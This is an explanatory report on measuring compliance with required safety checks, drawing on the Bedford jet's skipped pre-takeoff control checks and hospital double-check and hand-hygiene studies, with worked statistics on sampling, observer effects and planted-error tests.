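The aircraft also had a quick access recorder, which copies the flight data onto a removable memory card. The card held 303 hours of data and 176 takeoffs from the previous nine months, all by the same two pilots. A full control check is unmistakable in the data because each surface moves from one stop to the other. Excluding the accident, the NTSB found complete checks before 2 of the 175 takeoffs, partial checks covering one or two of the three types of surface before 16, and no check of any surface before the other 157.

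The NTSB called this "intentional, habitual noncompliance". The evidence for habit is very strong, but the evidence for intent is weaker because nobody could interview the pilots. The NTSB thought they had probably decided to skip the check at some point, but did not know whether they skipped it consciously on the last flight.

On all 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators had started to move normally by about 80 knots, so the lock cannot have been on. The pilots had repeatedly skipped the check without consequence. The NTSB suggests that people lose respect for a check that never finds a problem, and that two people who always work together can easily drift from the rules together. These two pilots had flown together for all of the aircraft's hours in 2014.

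The company had passed two voluntary safety audits, most recently in 2012. That audit confirmed that the company had the right checklists and relied on annual simulator tests to show that the pilots used them. The auditor did not watch a flight because none was scheduled during the visit. The company's chief pilot, who was one of the two pilots, was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedures.

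The NTSB acknowledges that an observer in the cockpit might not have discovered the habit either. A contract pilot who had flown with one of the two several years earlier said that his colleague had made a full control check before every flight. The colleague may have stopped doing so later, or he may have been more careful with an outsider beside him. The data on the memory card do not go back far enough to show which.

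### Control checks across business aviation

The NTSB had no data on how often other business crews skipped the control check, so it asked NBAA to find out. The answer came in NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), which analysed recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. The flights involved 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. A check was complete if every surface that the manufacturer required pilots to check had moved fully in both directions, allowing for the accuracy of the sensors. NBAA's results look very different from those for the Bedford crew:

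| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, 175 earlier takeoffs | NBAA study, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1.1%) | 118,375 (82.3%) |
| Partial | 16 (9.1%) | 22,458 (15.6%) |
| None | 157 (89.7%) | 2,923 (2.0%) |

The Bedford pilots were outliers on these figures, although the NTSB had suggested they might not be. They skipped the check entirely about 44 times as often as the average crew. But incomplete checks were common overall, at nearly 18% of flights.

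The average could hide other crews like the one at Bedford. The aircraft in the study averaged about 379 flights each, so eight aircraft whose crews never checked the controls could account for all 2,923 flights without a check. So could every crew forgetting the check once in 50 flights. An operator would deal with these two problems very differently, but NBAA does not give the results by aircraft or crew that would distinguish them.

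The true rate for business aviation may well be higher. NBAA says that only 1% of business operators had a flight data monitoring programme, and those that did were probably more concerned about procedures than other operators. The company at Bedford had no such programme. But some of the partial checks may have been nearly complete, since a surface that stopped just short of the required movement did not count as fully checked.

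NBAA also looked at whether news of the accident changed crews' behavior. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.8% before the accident to 1.5% afterwards. The accident may have caused some of this fall, but the highest monthly figure, 6.3%, came in January 2013, well over a year before the accident, so the rate may already have been declining. The share with partial checks did not change significantly. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB had published its final report, 17.6% of flights still lacked a complete check, almost exactly the average for the whole period.

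### What accidents cannot show

Accidents are a highly selected sample of flights, so they can show that a missed check is dangerous and how other defences fail along with it, but not how often crews miss the check. If investigators had examined only the last flight at Bedford, they could not have told whether the crew had skipped the check just once or nearly every time.

The NTSB's 1994 study of 37 major accidents involving crew errors found that pilots had failed to monitor or challenge each other adequately in 31 of them (84%). This is a good reason to study monitoring, but it does not show how often monitoring fails on flights in general, or that inadequate monitoring usually leads to an accident. Berman, who counted even trivial lapses, recorded an average of 6.5 monitoring deviations per flight on 60 flights that ended safely.

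To estimate how much a missed check adds to the risk, one needs to know how often crews miss it on ordinary flights. The NTSB notes that the 1994 study included ten takeoff accidents, and that in six of them the crew had not started a checklist or had performed it inadequately. What this implies depends on how often the same thing happens on takeoffs that end safely:

| Assumed share of safe takeoffs with a missed or inadequate checklist | Odds of an accident, compared with a properly performed checklist |
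|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 times as high |
| 30% | 3.5 times as high |
| 60% | The same |

The calculation divides the odds of a faulty checklist among the accidents (6 to 4) by the odds among safe takeoffs. With only ten accidents, the results are very uncertain even if the assumed share is right. They also do not prove that the faulty checklists caused the accidents, since a crew that skips checklists may be careless in other ways. In these six cases, though, investigators had separate evidence of a causal link, such as flaps the crew had not extended.

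Degani and Wiener (1990) searched the NTSB's records and an international database of 12,000 reports for *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They decided against a statistical analysis because most of the reports described what had happened to the aircraft without explaining what kind of checklist error had contributed.

Successful checks are missing from this evidence. If a pilot notices during a checklist that the flaps are up and extends them, the flight continues and no investigator hears about it. A collection of accidents will therefore make checklists look less useful than they are.

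A clean accident record is weak evidence of careful checking. A Boeing article that the NTSB cites in its Detroit report found that 80% of airlines flying the company's aircraft had no crew-caused accidents over ten years. Some of those airlines may have checked very carefully, and others may have been lucky. The Bedford pilots had flown their jet for about seven years before the crash, and their last 175 safe takeoffs would have looked like a good record to anyone who had not seen the data on the memory card.

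## Choosing a sample and allowing for the observer

Auditors who watch ordinary work avoid the selection problem of accident records, but they can create a similar one by visiting only on weekday mornings or following only the nurses who welcome an observer. Their results also depend on how many people they watch, how consistently they score them, and how much those people change their behaviour because they are being watched.

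### Which shifts, people and checks to observe

People follow rules less closely as a shift goes on. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied more than 13.7 million occasions when caregivers at 35 hospitals were supposed to clean their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the research, *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), puts average compliance at about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. An audit that always starts with the shift will observe staff when compliance is highest. Caregivers also complied more after a longer break between shifts, so the sample should include people near the end of a run of shifts as well as people just back from days off.

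Observers should not choose their own times, because they may prefer quiet hours or friendly wards. Glowicz, Landon and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, recommend a random schedule that ward staff do not know about. They cite research in one intensive care unit where the most representative times to observe included midnight and 4 a.m.

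The people being observed can also affect the sample. Captains were flying on 37 of Berman's 60 flights, and Dismukes and Berman calculate that chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 7% of the time. They suggest that some captains may have decided to fly when they learned someone would be watching.

A purely random sample will include few of the rare checks, which may be the most important ones. Suppose 5% of a ward's required checks are for chemotherapy, and nurses perform 80% of the routine checks but only half of the chemotherapy ones. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 chemotherapy checks, too few to measure their rate. The auditor could instead observe 150 of each kind. Pooling the results would then give a rate of 65%, much too low for the ward as a whole. Weighting each kind by its share of the required checks gives the correct figure, 78.5%.

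### Repeated observations of the same person

Suppose an auditor watches 30 nurses ten times each and finds that they perform 240 of 300 required checks, or 80%. If the 300 observations were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300), or about 4.5 percentage points. But they are not independent, because a nurse who skips one check is more likely than her colleagues to skip the next. Her tenth check therefore adds less information about the ward than another nurse's first.

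Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain how to correct for this. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the share of all the variation in results that lies between people. At 0, two checks by the same nurse are no more alike than two checks by different nurses. At 1, every nurse either always checks or never does. If the auditor observes each person m times, the design effect is

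1 + ρ × (m − 1)

With a ρ of 0.1 and ten checks per nurse, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. The audit's 300 observations are therefore only as precise as about 158 independent ones (300 / 1.9). The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 1.9, increasing from 4.5 to 6.2 points.

The same number of observations can give very different margins:

| Nurses | Checks per nurse | Total checks | Design effect | Margin (percentage points) |
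|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Doubling the number of nurses reduces the margin much more than watching the same nurses twice as often. With only 30 nurses, more watching could not bring the margin below about 4.5 points. These calculations treat the nurses as a sample from a larger staff. If the 30 are the entire staff and the auditor wants to know only about them, differences between nurses add much less uncertainty.

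The right value of ρ is hard to know in advance. Killip and colleagues say that it usually lies between 0.01 and 0.02 in studies of people, but it can be higher for checks, which may depend more on personal habit. *Hands washing, glove use, and avoiding recontamination before aseptic procedures at birth*, a study of birth attendants in Zanzibar, reports a ρ of 0.28 for cleaning the hands, 0.04 for putting on new gloves, and 0.08 to 0.10 for not contaminating hands or gloves afterwards. At 0.28, the margin in the example would be 8.5 points. An auditor should therefore estimate ρ in a pilot, separately for each kind of check if possible.

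Individual compliance rates can exaggerate the differences between people when each person is observed only a few times. In the European intensive care units covered by *Improved individual hand hygiene compliance with a multimodal hand hygiene intervention*, 26% of staff never complied before a hand-hygiene campaign and 16% always did. But observers had seen about a third of the staff in fewer than four sessions, and someone seen only twice could easily score 0% or 100% by chance.

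Compliance with checks also clusters by workplace. Health workers in Mali were supposed to watch pregnant women swallow their malaria tablets, and according to *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment*, the design effect for this step was 21 because clinics differed so much. At that level, 1,000 observations give about as much information as 50 independent ones. An audit of a whole hospital should therefore cover many wards, even if that means fewer observations on each.

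Guidance on sample size often ignores clustering. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Appropriate number of observations for determining hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers*, calculated that 61 observations were enough to estimate a rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. Their formula assumes that every observation is independent. With ten observations per person and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, an auditor would need about 116 observations for the same precision.

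Park and colleagues also cite the World Health Organization's advice to observe at least 200 opportunities per ward in each period when comparing compliance before and after a change. Even if all 200 opportunities in each audit were independent, the difference between two rates near 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so a rise from 80% to 85% could easily be due to chance.

### When observers see no skipped checks

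If an auditor watches 100 independent checks and staff perform all of them, the true rate of skipping may still be above zero. If staff skipped 3% of checks, the chance of seeing 100 performed in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. This is the basis of the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule states that when an event does not occur in n observations, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n.

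To show that staff skip fewer than 1% of checks, an auditor would therefore need about 300 independent observations with no skips. If the observations are clustered, the auditor should replace n with the effective sample size. With a design effect of 1.9, 100 observations count as about 53, and the upper limit rises to nearly 6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which explains the same rule for drug trials, also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the event. The rule applies only if the observer recognises every skipped check. An observer who counts a glance towards the pump as a check may record no skips however long the audit lasts.

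### Agreement between observers

Two observers independently score the same 100 checks, with these results:

| | Observer B: done | Observer B: not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A: done | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Observer A: not done | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 85 checks, but some of that agreement is luck. If they scored at random in these proportions, both would choose "done" for 0.78 × 0.77, or about 60% of checks, and "not done" for 0.22 × 0.23, or about 5%. That makes 65% in total. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

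(0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

This problem does not show in the observers' overall rates, which were 78% and 77%. Of the 30 checks that at least one observer scored as missed, both observers scored only 15 as missed. The audit might still give a reasonable overall rate, but a manager could not rely on it to identify which checks staff had missed.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, as well as on how often the observers agree. If two observers agree that 43 checks were done and 42 were not, and disagree on 15, kappa is 0.70. If they agree that 84 were done and one was not, and again disagree on 15, kappa is 0.04. Raw agreement is 85% in both cases. It is therefore best to publish the full table of the observers' answers, especially for a check that staff nearly always perform.

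Observers' standards can drift, so pairs of observers should score some of the same checks throughout the audit as well as in the pilot. This matters most for comparisons over time. *Assessing the COVID-19 legacy on hand hygiene* compares compliance before and after the pandemic using observations by medical students. The students had the same training, but nobody recorded kappa, so readers cannot tell how much of any change came from the observers.

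### How much people change when someone is watching

Hand hygiene is convenient for measuring the observer effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, because electronic dispensers count each use whether or not an auditor is nearby. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used a system that recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the auditors' locations. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight during the same periods and 1.07 for the same visible dispensers the week before.

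The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so their arrival, rather than a busy period on the units, probably caused most of the increase. Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patients' rooms.

Later researchers found increases there too. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, had a medical student sit in four-bed rooms of a German intensive care unit, after telling the nurses that she was observing hand hygiene. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues studied two transplant wards in Toronto in *Out of sight, out of mind*. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) studied another German intensive care unit in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*. In São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* also used infrared sensors to count the times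 staff should have cleaned their hands.

| Research | Measure | Auditor present | No auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues | Uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 |
| Hagel and colleagues | Uses per room per hour | 21 | 8 |
| Vaisman and colleagues | Uses per hour in the room nearest the auditor | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Rahe and colleagues | Uses per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| São Paulo | Share of opportunities taken | 65–71% | 40% |

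The first four rows show how often staff used the dispensers, but the number of times they should have used them may also have differed. The São Paulo figures avoid this problem, but the system there ran day and night, so the 40% includes hours when no auditor would normally visit. Still, the effect is in the same direction in all the results. In Toronto it disappeared within an hour of the auditor's departure, and Rahe and colleagues found that use fell back immediately.

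Hagel and colleagues reject the idea of a standard correction, such as dividing the observed rate by three, because the effect depends on how well staff comply to begin with. The observer matters too. Rahe and colleagues' student recorded 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80–85% in the same unit. Even the correction within that unit is uncertain. Rahe and colleagues reduced the student's figure by about 24%, to 53%, but the fall from 3.9 uses to 2.6 is a third, which would give about 47%.

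The effect can even reverse a comparison between groups. At a hospital in Taiwan, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, matched 3,047 open observations with secret ones by occupation, department, place and time:

| Staff | Open observation | Secret observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% |
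| All staff | 78% | 55% |

Nurses seemed much better than physicians when they knew they were being watched, and slightly worse when they did not. Some of the difference between the open and covert results may come from the scoring, because most of the open observers were nurses and the covert observers were students. But an auditor who saw only the open observers' results might have sent only the physicians for training.

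Not every comparison finds that open observation raises compliance. In *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025) found 58.4% compliance with open observation and 60.3% with secret observation in nine intensive care units in Iran. They suggest that staff were used to being watched or had noticed the secret observers. The secret observers were nurses from the same units and may also have scored their colleagues generously.

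The observer effect could be smaller for other required checks than for hand hygiene. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect is larger when the task is easy, opportunities are frequent and compliance is low. Pressing a dispenser takes a second, but a nurse who wants an observer to see a double-check still has to find a free colleague.

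### Reducing the observer effect

One remedy is for the observer to stay until people get used to being watched. In the Sydney study of double-checking, observers trained on the wards for several weeks before the count began. This is expensive because the hospital pays for weeks of observation it cannot use. There is also no agreed point at which staff have adjusted, though plotting compliance by day can help. If compliance starts high and declines, the auditor should probably discard the early sessions.

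Glowicz and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, with frequent, unannounced visits of 1 to 15 minutes by observers whom the staff don't know. That may work for hand hygiene, but it is a poor fit for double-checks because an observer who leaves after ten minutes may see a nurse prepare a drug and miss the check.

A promise of confidentiality, like the one in LOSA, removes the fear of punishment but not the wish to look competent. It also limits what managers can do about individuals. The promise should state what observers will do if a patient is in danger, since they cannot ethically stay silent.

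Continuous video removes the need for a visiting observer, whose arrival everyone notices, but Glowicz and colleagues still class it as open observation because staff and patients should know about the cameras. They note that hospitals may need patients' consent, and can protect privacy by pointing cameras only at the places where staff clean their hands or by fitting curtains over the lenses. A narrow view is enough for a hand-rub dispenser, but it could easily miss half of a bedside double-check.

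Software can now score such recordings. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*, a review, describes a burns unit where an automatic system measured compliance about 12 percentage points lower than human observers did. According to the review, people may still behave differently because they know they are being monitored. But a permanent recorder seems to affect people much less than a visitor does. Staff in Hagel and colleagues' unit knew that the dispensers counted every use, yet they used them far more when the student was in the room.

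Existing records are even better when they include the check. People can't change their past behaviour for an auditor who arrives later, as the flight data from the Bedford jet showed. Records also cover far more of the work. Hagel and colleagues say that direct observation often samples only 1–3% of hand-hygiene opportunities. But a dispenser's records don't show whether a nurse or a visitor used it. An organisation also loses trust if it collects data for one purpose and then uses them to judge its staff. It should tell staff about the new use beforehand and remove names where it can.

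### Consent and covert observation

Secret observation is the most direct way to avoid the observer effect and the hardest to justify, because people cannot consent to something they don't know about. It is also hard to conceal. Wu and colleagues used students who were already on the wards for their training and taught them to memorise a code for each event, such as "14R" for using hand rub between two patients. The students received 30 US cents for each opportunity they reported, which could have tempted them to report more than they had seen.

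Researchers have found several compromises between full consent and complete secrecy. For *Helping hands*, a trial with Dutch hospital nurses, an ethics committee allowed observers to present the subject as general patient safety, provided that the researchers kept the nurses' data anonymous and got each patient's verbal permission. In *The impact of COVID-19 pandemic on hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers*, a study at a Chinese hospital, staff were informed through hospital policy that their hand hygiene was monitored, but observers did not tell them when. The ethics committee waived individual consent, partly because asking for it would have defeated the purpose.

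In Tanzanian labour wards, researchers told birth attendants that they were studying the quality of care, without mentioning hand hygiene. *A Practical Guide to Using Time-and-Motion Methods to Monitor Compliance* reports that this probably concealed the subject of the study everywhere except the facility in Zanzibar that had hosted the pilot. That facility also had the highest compliance, which is what one would expect if knowing the subject changes behaviour, though a single facility is weak evidence.

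For most workplace audits, the Chinese arrangement seems a reasonable model. Staff know that audits happen and what the organisation will do with the data, but not which days the observers will come. Complete secrecy is harder to defend, particularly when managers could use the results against individuals. Staff who discover a secret audit may also distrust later ones.

### When the observed rate is an upper bound

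If people check more carefully when someone is watching, the observed rate is an upper limit on the usual rate. In the example with 30 nurses, the observed rate was 80% with a margin of 6.2 points, so the usual rate is unlikely to be above about 86% and could be far lower.

This reasoning holds only if staff know what the observer wants to see, the observer misses few of the checks that staff perform, and the observed shifts are not unusually difficult. The first condition can fail if, for example, a nurse who wants to look thorough reads the label aloud to her colleague, which turns an independent check into a primed one. The second can fail when staff check silently, as happened in the Copenhagen operating theatre.

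An observed rate is most useful as an upper bound when it is low. Observers in Sydney saw independent double-checks for 1% of the doses that required them, and the rate is unlikely to have been much higher without observers. The observer effect is a more serious problem for the finding that 93.5% of doses got a completed check of any kind, because nurses may have asked for fewer checks when alone.

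The upper bound can also establish that an organisation has missed its own target. If a hospital requires 95% compliance and the bound is 86%, it has missed the target, whatever the size of the observer effect. If it requires only 70%, an observed rate of 80% doesn't establish whether it met the target, and the hospital needs a recorder or a less conspicuous observer to find out.

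## Testing whether a check catches errors

Even if a recorder shows that nurses on a ward complete every required double-check, the hospital doesn't know how many errors those checks catch, because most doses have no serious fault to find.

Researchers can test whether a check catches errors by planting a known number of them, such as an expired bottle or a pump set to the wrong rate, and counting how many the checkers find. A planted error could injure a real patient, so the hospital studies use mannequins and actors. The method also suits approval prompts, and researchers have tried it by showing planted commands to software testers.

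### When two people miss the same error

If each checker misses an error with probability p, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². When p = 0.1, both miss 1% of errors, so the second checker catches nine in ten of the errors the first one missed.

In practice, the second checker may be more likely to miss an error if the first has missed it. The correlation r measures this overlap, from 0 for independent misses to 1 if both people always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss is then

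p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second checker now catches fewer than half of the first one's misses. Here are some other values:

| Each checker misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of errors | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 10% of errors | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% of errors | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

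Hiring more careful checkers does not remove the problem of two checkers missing the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses roughly doubles the number that both miss, compared with independent misses. If each misses only 1%, the same correlation makes joint misses about 50 times as common.

A single ward can have a different r for each kind of error. The value should be near zero when one person miscalculates and high when the surroundings cause the mistake, as in ISMP Canada's example of a badly displayed decimal point.

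### What the observed mix of checks would let through

On a real ward, some checks are independent, some are primed, and some are incomplete or absent. The table below uses the mix that observers recorded in Sydney for doses that required a double-check. Suppose an independent check lets through 10% of the first nurse's errors, a primed check 60%, and an incomplete or absent check all of them. These three rates are illustrative, not measured.

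| Type of check | Share of doses | Assumed share of errors let through | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Primed | 92.5% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 6.5% | 100% | 6.5% |
| All doses | 100% | | 62.1% |

About 62% of the first nurse's errors would get through. The hospital's policy assumes that every check is independent, which would let through 10%.

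The overall share of errors let through depends almost entirely on the share that primed checks let through. If primed checks let through 30% of errors, the overall share falls to 34%, and if they let through 90%, it rises to 90%. The Sydney study found no significant link between required double-checks and errors, which is consistent with primed checks letting through a large share of errors but doesn't prove that they do.

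The example also suggests that a manager could stop more errors by making some primed checks independent than by raising compliance. If nurses replaced all the incomplete and absent checks with primed ones, compliance would reach 100%, but the share of errors getting through would fall only from 62% to about 60%. If they instead made a quarter of the primed checks independent, the share would fall to about 51%.

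### What nurses found in simulations

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to one of two tasks with a simulated patient. One group gave insulin, which required a double check at their hospital. The other gave midazolam, a sedative, which required only a single check. Each task contained a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) found the dose error, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). All the double-checking pairs found the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs.

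The dose result is weaker than it looks, because chance could explain the difference. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) gives an odds ratio of 5.0 with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 27.74. Koyama and colleagues also note that nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of policy. Even if the effect is real, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the dose error.

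In *Checking it twice*, White, Trbovich and colleagues tested ten chemotherapy nurses in a mock clinic, with actors as patients and frequent interruptions. Another actor played the first nurse and programmed the infusion pumps. Each participant checked 14 pumps as the second nurse, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one. The new checklist had a specific instruction to compare the patient's armband with the drug label and a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense.

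*Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) describes a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. Working in pairs, 172 nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with four planted errors. The median pair completed only one of the seven parts of a proper double-check. The exercise had no single-check group, and both people took part in the whole task, so the results cannot show what a second person adds.

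Detection varied enormously with the type of error:

| Planted error | Share found | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 100% | Douglass and colleagues |
| Wrong pump settings | 80–90% | White and colleagues |
| Wrong patient, with a specific checklist line | 80% | White and colleagues |
| Expired drug | 63% | Hannou and colleagues |
| Wristband differs from the patient's record | 60% | Hannou and colleagues |
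| Wrong strength or form of the drug | 55% | Hannou and colleagues |
| Allergy noted in the patient's record | 55% | Hannou and colleagues |
| Label does not match the order | 45–60% | White and colleagues |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 33% | Douglass and colleagues |
| Wrong patient, without a specific checklist line | 15% | White and colleagues |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0% | White and colleagues |

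Nurses did best when they could compare two things in front of them and knew which two to compare. They did worst when they had to judge whether the order itself was right, and the general reminder to think did not help. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the weight-based error in Douglass and colleagues' trial as one example of this second task. A hospital therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of error it wants the double-check to catch.

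Simulations without planted errors are harder to interpret. For *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019) filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses as they treated a mannequin of a critically ill baby. The teams gave 180 doses, and the errors were their own. In the most serious one, a nurse read the dose for a different drug on the line above and prepared 160 milligrams of an anaesthetic instead of 32. The researchers counted 29 errors made before the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the faulty step but missed the mistake.

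Appelbaum and colleagues defined a medication error as one that had reached the patient, so their count may exclude mistakes that a double-check corrected. The 14 cases do show that two people can check the right step and still miss the error. If the researchers had planted errors, they would have known how many there were to find.

### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook, who led the Sydney study, later ran a larger simulation trial and describes it in a hospital trade press article, *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. Nurses found 66.3% of the planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with double-checks, which took about five minutes longer per set.

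A nurse who finds 66.3% of errors misses 33.7%, so by the formula, two nurses whose misses were independent would both miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, about twice that. If each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone, the correlation between their misses (r) was about 0.5, even though they checked separately.

Nurses with at least five years' experience found 63% of errors alone and 83% with an independent double-check, while less experienced nurses found 73% alone and 67% with a double-check. If the second checker missed all the same errors as the first, the detection rate would stay the same, so correlated misses cannot explain the fall among less experienced nurses. It may be due to chance, or the nurses may have checked less carefully when they knew that a colleague would check too.

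### Why the second person misses it too

Most hospital policies try to address the priming explanation. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, pairs found both errors more often when they checked independently than when one nurse primed the other. But the researchers did not assign pairs to these two ways of checking, and they had only 21 double-checking pairs to compare.

Priming can also persist after a checklist is redesigned. White and colleagues arranged their new checklist so that the second nurse copied the settings from the pump before looking at the order. They expected nurses to find more programming errors, but detection did not improve. They concluded that the nurses now formed their expectations from the pump and, when they read the order, saw what they expected to see.

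Another explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. In Westbrook's trial, less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to find errors in pairs than alone. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than single checkers.

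Nurses recognise this problem more readily in others. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said some of their colleagues did. Although 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, 83% were confident that they would detect every important inconsistency, a larger share than any of the simulations supports.

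A second person may also fail to help when both rely on the same machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone, all with automated aids. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss an event that the automation had failed to report, and to follow a wrong instruction from it when other information contradicted it. If a person working alone missed 40% of unreported events, two people with independent misses would both miss only 16%. Training people about these mistakes made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing unreported events. The experiment cannot separate social loafing, in which crew members rely on each other, from the effect of sharing the same faulty source.

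A check can fail even after someone has found the error, if that person defers to a senior colleague. Douglass and colleagues saw junior nurses suspect a mistake and then drop the matter when a more senior nurse reassured them. This can happen even when the check is independent, because a nurse can calculate the dose separately, get a different answer and still give in. Reluctance to challenge a superior may also partly explain why first officers in Berman's cockpit study corrected fewer deviations than captains did.

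### The case for selective checks

ISMP recommends independent double-checks only for a small number of high-risk tasks, patients and drugs. A hospital should first decide which error it wants to catch and whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Barcode scanning is more reliable than a second person for confirming the drug and the patient, but a second nurse may be the best protection against wrong pump settings or mixed-up lines. In cancer care, several people may recalculate a patient's body surface area while nobody confirms that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having one of them confirm the day instead would add more protection than another recalculation.

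ISMP supports this advice with detection rates of up to 95%, which would reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% figures come from pharmacy work, and nurses in the simulations detected far fewer of most kinds of error. ISMP also cites the improvement White and colleagues found in detecting patient identity errors, but doesn't mention the unsuitable orders that nobody caught.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, rated three as good, and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP replied in a PSQH article that all seven studies that had tested the effect found fewer errors with double-checks. This overstates the evidence, because the numbers in at least two of the seven are too small to support either side. One recorded four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. In the other, nine of ten errors reached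 the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check.

In the largest hospital trial in the review, nurses on three Australian wards for older patients gave 129,234 doses of ordinary medicines over 46 weeks. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, a difference of one error for about every 1,160 double-checks. If each double-check took the 6.4 minutes measured in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of the second nurse's time. The trial relied partly on voluntary reports and probably missed errors, so the true figure may be lower. Still, the estimate suggests why it matters which doses are double-checked, since 124 hours is a lot of time to spend preventing a late vitamin tablet but perhaps a reasonable amount for preventing a fatal overdose.

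Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is reassuring, but the most serious errors are so rare that the unit could have missed a small rise. Westbrook and ISMP both want far fewer double-checks. They disagree mainly about whether the hospital or the nurse should choose which ones remain.

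### What researchers still need to test

None of these trials randomly assigned nurses to independent and primed checks, so the difference between the 10% and 60% in the earlier example remains a guess. None of the studies Koyama and colleagues reviewed measured harm to patients. Simulations may also overstate how many errors people catch. Nurses in Westbrook's trial had 640 chances to find an error in 1,160 doses, but a nurse who has found nothing serious for months may look less carefully.

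Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British research programme, begun in January 2025, that may answer some of these questions. Researchers will observe double-checks on wards and measure the errors during them. They will then help staff move to single-checking in a trial that staggers the change across groups. The trial should show whether hospitals can drop double-checks without harming more patients, but not whether independent checks work better than primed ones.

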